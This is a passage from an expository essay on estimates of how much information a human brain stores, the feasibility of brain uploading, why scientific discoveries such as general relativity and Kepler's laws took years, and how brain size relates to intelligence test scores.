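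This limit is uncertain. Zheng and Meister describe it as a lifetime of learning at the pace of a champion at memorising cards, but they put the champion's pace at about 18 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. At 100 bits per second, the highest estimate for the visual bottleneck, the total would be 39 gigabytes. Any learning that bypasses awareness would add to the total. Chance also affects how a brain grows, producing random details in its wiring that come from neither the genes nor the senses. These details may not affect what a person knows, but an exact copy might have to include them.

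Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that people retain around 10^9 bits, or about 125 megabytes. Thomas Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research, treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the experiments Landauer drew on. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests that often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, since even a vague memory can be enough to pick the right answer. To account for correct guesses, many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

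Landauer converted the difference in scores to bits and divided it by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, that would come to 2.9×10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes. Landauer also made estimates that allowed for forgetting and others based on how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory.

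Merkle considered the result accurate only to within a factor of ten and noted that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. He still preferred it to estimates based on the brain's hardware, because nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory. Von Neumann's early estimate of 10^20 bits was even higher, because it counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

Byrnes used a third method in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. He guessed that they could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that GPT-3 stored 100 times as much of this material as any person. That gives about one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it.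 As a check, he calculated that learning 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to about 10 gigabytes.

The factor of 100 is the weakest part of this argument. Jacob Cannell found it implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people are better mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributed to how the brain learns, not how much it stores. Another commenter thought Byrnes was assuming his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already contained everything human-level language requires. Byrnes asked what hundreds of extra gigabytes could consist of, given that programs for recognising speech or controlling robots can probably be compressed to less than a gigabyte each. But those programs did not match people either, so their size indicates only how much storage decent performance requires.

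In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain stored references to whole words. It could take up much more if Peek remembered what the pages looked like. Peek had also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress than ordinary prose.

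Peek's case is hard to reconcile with a limit of 10 bits per second. Taking in 3 gigabytes at that rate would take 76 years without sleep, and Peek died at 58. The conflict is smaller if his brain fully exploited the predictability of English. At one bit per character, 9,000 books of 500,000 characters each contain about 0.56 gigabytes, which would take 14 years at 10 bits per second. At the 28 to 45 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for reading, it would take three to five years. Without a careful test of how much Peek could recite, his case can't serve as a measurement, but it is a reason to leave room for error.

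### Why the store may exceed its contents

By Byrnes's original figure, the brain has more than 1,000 synapses for every bit it has learned. Even if it has learned 100 gigabytes, it has more than 100 synapses per bit. Such a large surplus would be odd if synapses only stored facts, but the extra synapses could have several other uses.

Some of the brain's connections may be redundant. A computer memory that keeps three copies of each bit, in case one fails, needs three times as many cells as it has bits to store. Someone Byrnes consulted thought brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models, and use far more connections than they need because neurons are noisy and sometimes die. Extra connections might also help a brain learn from fewer examples. Zheng and Meister add that the ways real synapses can learn may waste space, but that the brain has plenty to spare.

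The brain may also need to store the same information in many places. In an artificial network for image recognition, one set of parameters for detecting edges can serve the whole picture. Byrnes thought that the visual cortex doesn't share parameters this way, and he expected each small patch of it to need its own synapses for detecting edges. This explanation covers only the visual cortex, about 18 percent of the human cortex, but it suggests a more general one. A synapse does calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

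In 2024, Byrnes added a third explanation, based on how people learn. He suggested that most of the brain's capacity may hold a vast number of weak hypotheses, while a small part holds what the person believes. For example, someone who falls ill after certain meals might begin by faintly suspecting fifty ingredients. Each new meal makes some of them slightly more likely and others less so, until the evidence points to shellfish. That conclusion fits in a few words, but reaching it required keeping track of forty-nine suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

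The same idea would explain why, in machine learning, training a large network and then compressing it often works better than training a small one from the start. Once training is over, an engineer can throw away the weak hypotheses and keep the conclusions. The idea would also mean that a compressed copy of a brain might know everything the original knew but be much worse at learning anything new.

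Landauer had suggested another use for the surplus in 1986, when he speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than they need for storage. None of these explanations has been tested well enough to say how much of the surplus it accounts for, and they could all be partly right.

### Small files that take more work

A smaller file can be harder to use. The first trillion digits of pi take up about 415 gigabytes. A program that calculates them takes up far less space, but it needs many hours to reach the last digit, which a computer with the full list can look up at once.

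Extra copies can save work too. If a phone book with a million entries is sorted by name, a reader who wants to find out who has a certain number might have to check every entry. A second copy, sorted by number, adds no information and doubles the amount of paper, but it reduces the search to about 20 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining entries and 2^20 is about a million.

The commenter who thought that simulating a brain would take 100 graphics cards made the same point about the brain's many synapses. Byrnes's comparison with GPT-3 was too uncertain to show whether that point is correct.

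Byrnes applied the same trade-off to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes suspected that this was too little to hold the knowledge needed to deal with a world as complicated as ours, and he thought the chip was probably too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out afresh each time.

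He expected the problem to be manageable on a faster machine. He guessed that updating weak hypotheses matters for less than 1 percent of the spikes that reach synapses, and that a program could handle the rest with a much smaller store of settled beliefs. If he is right, a computer could keep the large store for learning and use the small one for nearly everything else, but nobody has written such a program. The 5 gigabytes come from the rate at which people take in information, while the 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second come from counting synapses. Using both numbers to describe one machine requires showing that the same program could achieve both.

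### Copying one person

Copying a particular person requires more than general knowledge and a typical human brain, and the most obvious way to get the rest is to map that person's brain. In 2024, researchers at Harvard University and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 terabytes. A similar project, published in 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 500 million synapses and produced 1.6 petabytes of data.

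A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, images of the whole brain would take up about 1.7×10^21 bytes. Sharma puts the world's digital data in 2024 at about 1.75×10^23 to 2×10^23 bytes, so the images of one brain would equal roughly 1 percent of the total.

The images are much larger than the map that researchers extract from them. The human sample has about 9 million bytes of images per synapse, and software needs most of that data only to trace the outlines of cells. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes three versions of a finished map. The simplest lists which neurons and which of their branches meet at each synapse, a fuller one adds the location of both sides of the synapse, and the fullest also adds their size.

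By a rough calculation, such a map might take up about 2.7 petabytes. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so identifying both neurons at each of 10^14 synapses takes 74 bits per synapse, or 925 terabytes in total. Recording the position of both sides of each synapse to within 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) takes about 144 more bits per synapse, which accounts for the rest. A more efficient code could shrink the list of connections to the 350 terabytes calculated earlier, or less. Even at 2.7 petabytes, the map would fit on about 140 drives, far fewer than the images need.

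### Jones's case against uploading

The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that such a map would not be enough to upload a mind. He defined uploading as a simulation whose outputs nobody could distinguish from the original brain's, and which could predict the person's future behaviour. By this standard, he was confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, and he doubted that it will ever be possible.

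Making the map would kill the person, or would have to wait until after death. Electron microscopes can resolve the finest connections only in thin slices, while magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain but shows details of around a millimetre. When Jones was writing, the worm *C. elegans* was the only animal whose nervous system had been fully mapped. By 2024, researchers had also mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons. This progress is consistent with Jones's expectation that someone would probably map a human brain within decades.

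Jones's main concern was that the map leaves out information a simulation would need. A dead, sliced brain no longer has its electrical activity, and the images do not show what its molecules were doing. A simulation would also need equations for every synapse. The numbers in those equations differ between synapses and change as the brain works, and Jones thought researchers would have to measure them all. The work of Bartol and colleagues weakens this point somewhat, because the images show the size of each spine, which indicates the strength of its synapse, but a model would need other numbers as well.

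Jones also saw no reason to expect the brain to have a level of description below which the details stop mattering. Engineers can predict what a phone's processor will do without tracking its atoms, but only because they designed it that way, and nobody designed the brain. Processing information in a brain also changes the physical parts that process it, for example by strengthening a synapse.

Jones concluded that the molecule is the basic unit of processing in living things. Many proteins change shape when another molecule binds to them, and a protein that becomes active only when certain chemicals are present works like a logic gate. Networks of such proteins allow an amoeba, which has no neurons, to respond to its surroundings. Neurons inherited these networks and added electrical signals. A faithful simulation would therefore have to track a brain's molecules, which he thought no foreseeable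 computer could do.

Supporters of whole brain emulation accept that much depends on this question. In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom called the property they need "scale separation", meaning that a model can leave out everything below some level of detail coarser than molecules and still behave correctly. They treated this as an assumption for research to test. In their view, a model does not need to track every molecule if the combined effect of many molecules follows simpler rules, much as a weather forecast uses air pressure without tracking individual air molecules.

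The argument from evolution shows that a brain need not have such a level, but not that it lacks one. Simple neuron models have predicted most of the spikes of much more detailed ones, which is some evidence for scale separation, but researchers had still not produced a convincing simulation from the worm's wiring map by 2020, which is evidence against it. Neither result comes close to settling the question for human brains, because a model can predict a neuron's spikes over a few seconds and still get wrong how its synapses change over years.

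Jones also argued that the brain is random, because water molecules constantly jostle its proteins. He traced this randomness to quantum physics and suggested, very tentatively, that it might make uploading impossible in principle. But his own standard is hard to defend if the brain is random, because even an identical brain in the same situation would sometimes act differently. A copy can only be expected to behave as the person might have behaved. A simulation could imitate that with random numbers, unless the source of the randomness matters, and Jones offered no evidence that it does.

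If he is right about molecules, nobody yet knows how large one person's file would have to be. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, a few petabytes or less might be enough, depending on which other details the model needs.

### What a file leaves undone

If the low estimates are right and a person learns only a few gigabytes in a lifetime, or even 100, then lack of storage is not what prevents a computer from knowing as much as a person. In 1988, Merkle drew a similar conclusion from Landauer's work. He suggested that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than already existed, if people knew how to organise it. Storage has become vastly cheaper since then, but people still do not know how to organise a mind.

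A file on a drive does nothing until a program uses it. GPT-3's parameters would fit on one hard drive, but they produce text only when a program multiplies them in the right order, on a machine that can fetch them from memory fast enough. The size of the file is also a poor guide to how much computation it took to make. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, about as many as a brain running at 10^15 operations per second would perform in ten years.

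The program needed to interpret a brain's stored data may be harder to obtain than the data. The order of a shuffled pack of cards can be stored in 226 bits only if the reader already knows what the 52 cards are, and a page of English can be stored at one bit per character only if the reader can predict English. Similarly, the small estimates of learned information assume a brain that can already interpret what it receives. The genome takes up less than a gigabyte, but only a growing body can currently turn it into such a brain, and nobody knows how to write a program that does the same.

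The brain's contents would be hard to extract even if they took up little space. Reading a brain with a microscope destroys it, and researchers don't know how to turn a map of synapses into a list of what the person knew. Dictating 4 gigabytes at 10 bits per second instead would take a hundred years.

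## Why scientific insight can take decades

At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 3×10^23 operations in ten years. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second gives a ten-year total of about 3×10^21 to 3×10^25.

If someone works on one problem for four hours a day, and a tenth of the brain's activity contributes to the work, only a sixtieth of the total, or about 5×10^21 operations, goes into the problem. Both fractions are guesses, but a tenfold error in either would matter less than the choice between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second for the brain's capacity.

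A decade of work contains far fewer deliberate thoughts than brain operations. Four hours a day for ten years is about 5×10^7 seconds, enough for about 50 million steps at one step a second. A problem that depends on 26 yes-or-no choices has 2^26, or about 67 million, possible solutions, so someone who tried them one at a time might not finish in ten years.

Neither total measures how much thinking an insight takes, which depends on how scientists spent the years and how much work remains once someone has the right data and question.

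### What filled the years

Historians can reconstruct some discoveries in detail from letters, notebooks and drafts. The table gives rough dates for three of them, although the stages overlapped.

| Stage | General relativity | Kepler's first two laws | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning existing work | 1912–13 | Mostly before 1600 | Mostly before 1837 |
| Gathering data | None needed | 1580–1600, by Tycho Brahe | Mainly 1831–36 |
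| Searching for the idea | 1911–13 and autumn 1915 | 1600–05 | 1837–38 |
| Checking, other work and delay | 1907–11 and 1913–15 | 1605–09 | 1838–59 |

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. He took the first step in 1907, when he proposed that no experiment could distinguish steady acceleration from a uniform gravitational field. *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* (Sauer, 2004) describes him as rather silent on the subject until 1911. Meanwhile, others developed mathematics that he would later need. His former teacher Hermann Minkowski rewrote Einstein's earlier theory of space and time in four dimensions, and other physicists developed the algebra to go with it.

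By the summer of 1912, Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time, and he realised that a full theory would need the geometry of curved spaces. He asked Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate and by then a professor of geometry in Zurich, to search the mathematical literature. Grossmann found the right methods in papers from 1869 and 1901 and in the work of Bernhard Riemann. Einstein took months to learn them. Norton, a historian of science, found beginner's questions and older methods in the early pages of Einstein's notebook from that winter. Later in the notebook, Einstein wrote Grossmann's name beside the formula for curvature on which the final theory rests.

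Einstein was looking for field equations, which specify how matter curves space and time. They had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted them to keep the same form in any system of coordinates. According to *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004), he considered and rejected the equations of general relativity about three years before he published them in November 1915.

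Janssen and Renn argue in Physics Today (2015) that Einstein mistook a simplified form of his equations for the theory itself. To compare equations for gravity with Newton's law, a physicist chooses convenient coordinates, which make several terms drop out. Physicists now return to the full equations for the next problem, but Einstein kept using the shortened ones. These failed for a rotating frame of reference, a case he cared about and one the full equations handle. Norton thinks that Einstein did see the coordinates as a free choice, but then gave them too much physical meaning. On either account, Einstein already had the mathematics he needed but misunderstood what it implied.

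In June 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published a different set of equations, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") equations. Einstein kept them for more than two years, even though they failed a test he made with his friend Michele Besso. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun shifts each century by 43 seconds of arc more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein and Besso calculated that the draft equations accounted for only 18 of those 43 seconds.

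In September 1915, Einstein rechecked the draft equations in a rotating frame and found that they did not work. In October he discovered a flaw in his proof that no other equations would work. He presented four papers on consecutive Thursdays in November. The third explained the whole 43 seconds of arc, and the fourth contained the final equations. He told a colleague that the key had been to redefine the gravitational field, replacing a single term with a sum of three similar ones.

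Historians still disagree about how Einstein returned to the equations he had earlier rejected. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* describes a shift from relying on physical intuition before 1912 to relying on mathematical simplicity later. Janssen and Renn think physics led him to the equations, but acknowledge that the surviving papers are not conclusive. In either case, he did not have to wait for a new measurement, because astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades.

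Johannes Kepler needed new measurements to find his first two laws, which say that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He used observations of Mars by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom he joined near Prague in 1600. The most useful ones showed Mars directly opposite the sun in the sky, and Brahe had recorded ten of these oppositions between 1580 and 1600. They happen only about every 26 months, so more thinking could not have produced the data sooner.

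Kepler began with a circular orbit. He fitted it to four of the oppositions by guessing two angles, calculating the result by hand and correcting the guess. He told his readers that he had done this at least 70 times. The orbit still disagreed with other observations by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements too much to ignore this, so he gave up the circle and spent much of the next few years on an egg-shaped orbit. In 1603 he remarked in a letter that the problem would be easy if the orbit were an ellipse, but he did not settle on the ellipse until 1605. A dispute with Brahe's heirs and a shortage of money helped delay his book until 1609.

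Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. Kepler first looked for such a relation in a book of 1596 and found the right one in 1618. He spent most of the 22 years in between on other things. A lack of data was probably not the main reason for the delay, since the distances that Copernicus had calculated in 1543 already fit the law to within about 6 percent, although a fit that rough might not have convinced Kepler. When he first thought of the law, in March 1618, he made a mistake in his arithmetic and rejected it for two months.

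Charles Darwin collected much of his evidence on a voyage around the world from 1831 to 1836. In July 1837 he began a notebook on how species change, and over the next year he tried and dropped several theories. In September 1838, after about fourteen months of searching, he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darwin concluded that individuals with useful variations would more often survive and pass them on. He wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, but published neither. In 1858, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing much the same idea, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year.

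Many writers have said that Darwin held back because he feared a scandal, but the historian John van Wyhe argued in 2007 that he had other work to finish first, including an eight-year study of barnacles. Darwin also kept thinking about the theory, and he didn't explain to his own satisfaction why one species splits into several until the 1850s. But the 22 years from his first notebook to his published book were almost twenty times as long as he took to find natural selection.

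The histories of Kepler's and Einstein's discoveries support the claim that insight is slow, but each search lasted several years rather than decades. These durations are uncertain because historians can only date what people wrote down, and apparently unrelated work may have helped. Famous discoveries may also be unusually difficult.

### Giving Kepler's problem to students

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. The participants did not know what the numbers measured or where they came from. Four found Kepler's third law, and a fifth came very close. The participants mostly searched by trying one kind of formula after another, and the creative processes the researchers saw in the successful attempts were ones people also use on ordinary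 problems.

The participants' methods resembled those of BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote to find laws in data. The earliest version follows a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one falls as the other rises, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays constant, the program reports a law.

The next table applies these rules to four of the planets, with distance (D) and period (P) measured relative to the Earth's.

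| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides one by the other to get D/P. This ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies D²/P by D/P. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

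For the six planets that Kepler knew, the three new columns take 18 multiplications and divisions, plus some comparisons. Kepler's brain would have performed something like 7×10^23 operations in the 22 years between his first attempt and his success. At least in this case, the last stage of the discovery needed very little computation. Later versions of BACON handled more variables and rediscovered laws such as Ohm's law of electrical resistance from data like those available to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century scientists. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon concluded that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving and needs no theory of its own.

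The experimenters had arguably already done the hardest part. Kepler had to suspect that a single rule connected all the planets, and to choose distance and period from everything that astronomers could measure about them. He also had to turn sightings of moving points of light into distances from the sun, which takes a theory of orbits. The students received a clean table with two columns and knew that there was a law to find. Even with these advantages and modern algebra, nine of the 14 did not come close to finding it.

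Choosing two quantities from a fixed list would add little work. Ten measurements for each planet form 45 pairs, so running the same 18 steps on every pair would take about 800 operations. The difficulty must lie elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what belongs on the list or in seeing that the question is worth asking. Nobody has counted the operations that either of these takes, and the programmers who gave BACON its rules already knew what kinds of law it should find.

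Langley later identified eight abilities that scientific discovery draws on. He found that earlier programs had combined some of them, and he treated integrating all eight in one system as a challenge for AI research. More recent AI systems have produced results on open problems, but BACON covers only a small part of what Kepler did.

Some ideas seem to come only after a person stops thinking about the problem. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of experiments in which people set a problem aside and later returned to it. Results varied between studies, but overall the break helped. It helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as listing uses for a brick, than with verbal or visual puzzles. It also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand.

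One explanation for insight after a break is that the brain keeps working on the problem unconsciously. If so, rest should help at least as much as a light distraction, since it leaves more of the brain free. But Sio and Ormerod found that, for verbal puzzles, undemanding tasks during the break helped more than rest. A distraction may help by making people forget a wrong approach. Both processes could be involved, and studies of short breaks from small puzzles cannot show whether an idea benefits from being set aside for years.

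### Discoveries made more than once

Darwin and Wallace are one of many pairs who had the same idea independently. John Napier and Jost Bürgi both invented logarithms in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus later that century. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. The usual explanation is that people can discover an idea once others have done the work it depends on. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both collected specimens in the tropics and read Malthus.

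Coincidence could also explain many of these cases. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three people do in 61, a ratio of 3. The sociologist Robert Merton had listed 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three, a ratio of 3.5. Random attempts at available problems would therefore produce roughly the observed pattern, even if no discovery were inevitable.

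In Price's picture, the apples must still be ripe, so ideas still need their prerequisites. But more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. If science works like this, many ideas are within reach but too few people are looking for them.

Some discoveries that seem to coincide were not made independently. The mathematician David Hilbert presented field equations for gravity on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his. But Einstein had lectured on a draft of his theory at Hilbert's university that summer. As Physics Today recounts, printer's proofs that surfaced in the 1990s show that Hilbert's theory was then still closer to Einstein's draft than to general relativity.

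The number of operations behind an insight is harder to estimate when the insight depends on other people's work. Einstein's theory relied on calculations and ideas from Riemann, Minkowski, Grossmann and many others. The total number of operations in Einstein's brain is far too high an estimate for his own part, but it could be too low for the whole discovery because it leaves out their work.

### Why slowness proves so little

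A job can take years simply because it is large. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number and offered a prize to anyone who could find its two prime factors. About 600 volunteers with some 1,600 computers found them in 1994, after eight months of calculation. Throughput limited their speed. The computers could do most of the work separately, so twice as many would have finished in roughly half the time.

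Other jobs take years because the steps have to happen in order. In 1999 Ronald Rivest, one of the cipher's inventors, set a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times, which he expected to take 35 years. Extra computers are almost no help, because each squaring starts from the result of the previous one. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop computer. Another team took about two months, using a chip it had configured to do each squaring faster.

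A third kind of delay comes from waiting for outside events, such as eclipses, that faster thinking would not bring any sooner. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers could check only during a total eclipse. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russian authorities detained him. British expeditions measured the bending in 1919.

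A discovery takes at least as long as the largest of W/R, D×L and E. W is the number of operations the discovery takes, and R is the number per second devoted to it. D is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before, and L is the time each step takes. E is the time taken by experiments and other outside events that must happen one after another.

Suppose that an insight takes W = 10^20 operations, the brain performs R = 10^15 operations per second, and the longest chain of dependent steps has D = 50 million steps of L = 1 second each. Then W/R is just over a day, while D×L is about 19 months of non-stop thinking. A brain with a thousand times the throughput but the same time per step would finish no sooner. If W were 10^24 instead, W/R would be about 32 years, and throughput would be the limit. The objection to treating throughput as the brain's capacity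 assumes that W is small, but a decade without success is compatible with either value of W, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

A modern computer could do the 70 trials in Kepler's calculations in well under a second. His brain is supposed to have run at about 10^15 operations per second, but he could use almost none of that activity for arithmetic. Whether he lacked throughput therefore depends on whether R counts everything the brain does or only the operations he could use on the problem.

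Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that some chains of steps cannot be shortened because some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run their rules step by step. Brains add to the difficulty because they produce a single stream of decisions and can hold only about five to seven items in working memory. But Wolfram also describes scientific progress as finding exceptions to irreducibility, where regularities let people skip steps. Kepler's laws, for example, give a good estimate of where Mars will be in a century without tracing every orbit in between. Irreducibility explains why some predictions are slow, but it does not show that discovering a law must take a long time.

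### Waiting for the world

Faster thinking would make long chains of thought take much less time. *What about the Singularity?* calculates that an AI with human-level ability, running a million times as fast as a person, would have more than 8,200 years of thinking time in 72 hours. But an experiment on how a new drug affects a mouse would still produce only three days of results in that time.

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against "thinkism", his term for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to predictions that a superhuman AI would cure diseases within days. Kelly wrote that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn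 nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

Kelly chose problems for which missing data is plainly an obstacle, but it is not always one. When Einstein developed general relativity, he already had the measurement that his theory needed to explain. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly added experience, imagination and persistence to the list of things that intelligence needs. Persistence can take years even without experiments, so not everything on his list involves waiting for new data.

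Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly criticised. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrowed an idea from economics to argue that more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he listed were the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. He thought intelligence could eventually get around some of these, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

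Amodei argued that a few discoveries, often new tools or methods, drive most of the progress in biology. He thought such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because a small number of people make most of them and many do not depend on one another. He guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubted that it could fit 100 years into one year, because experiments take time to run and researchers must repeat them. He says these are guesses, and his company would benefit from such an AI.

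Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. He says that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it. His summary leaves out that part of the delay came from discoveries that had to happen in order. The researchers who first reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 did not know what they were for. Biologists found good evidence that the sequences defend bacteria against viruses only between 2005 and 2007, and in 2012 two groups independently showed how to direct the system's cutting enzyme to a chosen piece of DNA. More biologists might have shortened the delay by studying the sequences sooner, so CRISPR still supports Amodei's view, but less strongly than he suggests.

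### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what would speed up a discovery.

| Change | Too few operations | Too many steps in order | Waiting for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many people or processors | Up to ten times faster | Little difference | Little difference |
| Every step of thinking ten times faster | Up to ten times faster | Up to ten times faster | Little difference |
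| All the data available at the start | Little difference | Little difference | Much faster |

Historians cannot rerun 1912 with ten Einsteins to see whether they would have made faster progress than one. The comparison is easier with AI programs, because engineers can run many copies on one problem, or one copy on faster hardware, and see which finishes first. The result would apply to that program and that problem, and people might be slow for a different reason. Laboratory experiments with people could make similar comparisons on a small scale, for example by giving a version of Kepler's problem to individuals and to groups, or by supplying some of the data late.

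History offers a rougher test of whether scientists are usually waiting for data or tools. If they are, a discovery should come soon after the last thing it needs. General relativity followed Minkowski's four-dimensional version of special relativity by seven years, with little progress in some of them. Kepler's third law came 75 years after Copernicus published usable planetary distances. Malthus's essay was forty years old when Darwin read it, and a Scottish landowner, Patrick Matthew, had published the outline of natural selection in 1831. These delays suggest that waiting for data is not the whole explanation. But it is much easier to tell what a discovery needed after it has been made, and very few people may have been looking for these discoveries.

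Einstein's two years with the draft equations do not fit well in any column of the table. He already had the data, and exposing the mistake did not take years of calculation. He had considered the rotating frame before and convinced himself that the equations worked for it. More or faster operations would have helped him only if they had made him doubt his answer sooner.

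## Why equal throughput gives unequal ability

Counting spikes at synapses gives nearly the same number of operations per second for every healthy adult. The largest normal brains have about twice the volume of the smallest, while estimates of operations per second for one typical brain differ by a factor of 10,000. Yet Kepler found the law relating the planets' distances and periods, and most of the people to whom Qin and Simon gave the same numbers did not. The contrast is clearer with computers, because two programs on the same machine can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same operations per second.

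### Brain size and test scores

Researchers cannot count the operations in a living brain, so they measure its volume with a scanner and compare that with the person's score on an intelligence test. The correlation between the two would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if volume predicted the score exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with volume.

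The first study to compare brain volume and IQ using magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, tested 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51. Later studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. The correlation in healthy people was 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Other reasonable choices of data and method gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. The 0.24 estimate may be a little high, because there were signs that weak results had often gone unpublished.

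The UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers all have the same kind of scan, largely avoids that problem. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, announced their analysis in advance and used 13,608 participants. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores after allowing for height, socioeconomic status and ancestry. Their main test had 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and such a rough measure tends to lower a correlation. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests and found a correlation of 0.276.

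On the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.276 means that a brain about 10 percent larger than average goes with a score about four points higher. Among people with the same brain volume, scores would still vary almost as much as in the general population, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

Brain size probably does have a small effect on intelligence. If large brains and high test scores went together only because some families are better off, the link should disappear between siblings. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, an early study of 36 sibling pairs, found a correlation of about zero, but a sample that small could easily miss a weak effect. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) found in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score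 higher.

Genetic evidence also supports this. If a larger brain raises intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores, but a variant that raises scores might do so without enlarging the brain, such as by adjusting how synapses change. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a study that found this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants linked to intelligence affected volume in the same direction. The result for the volume variants weakened when larger studies added more of them. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for the true cause, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions.

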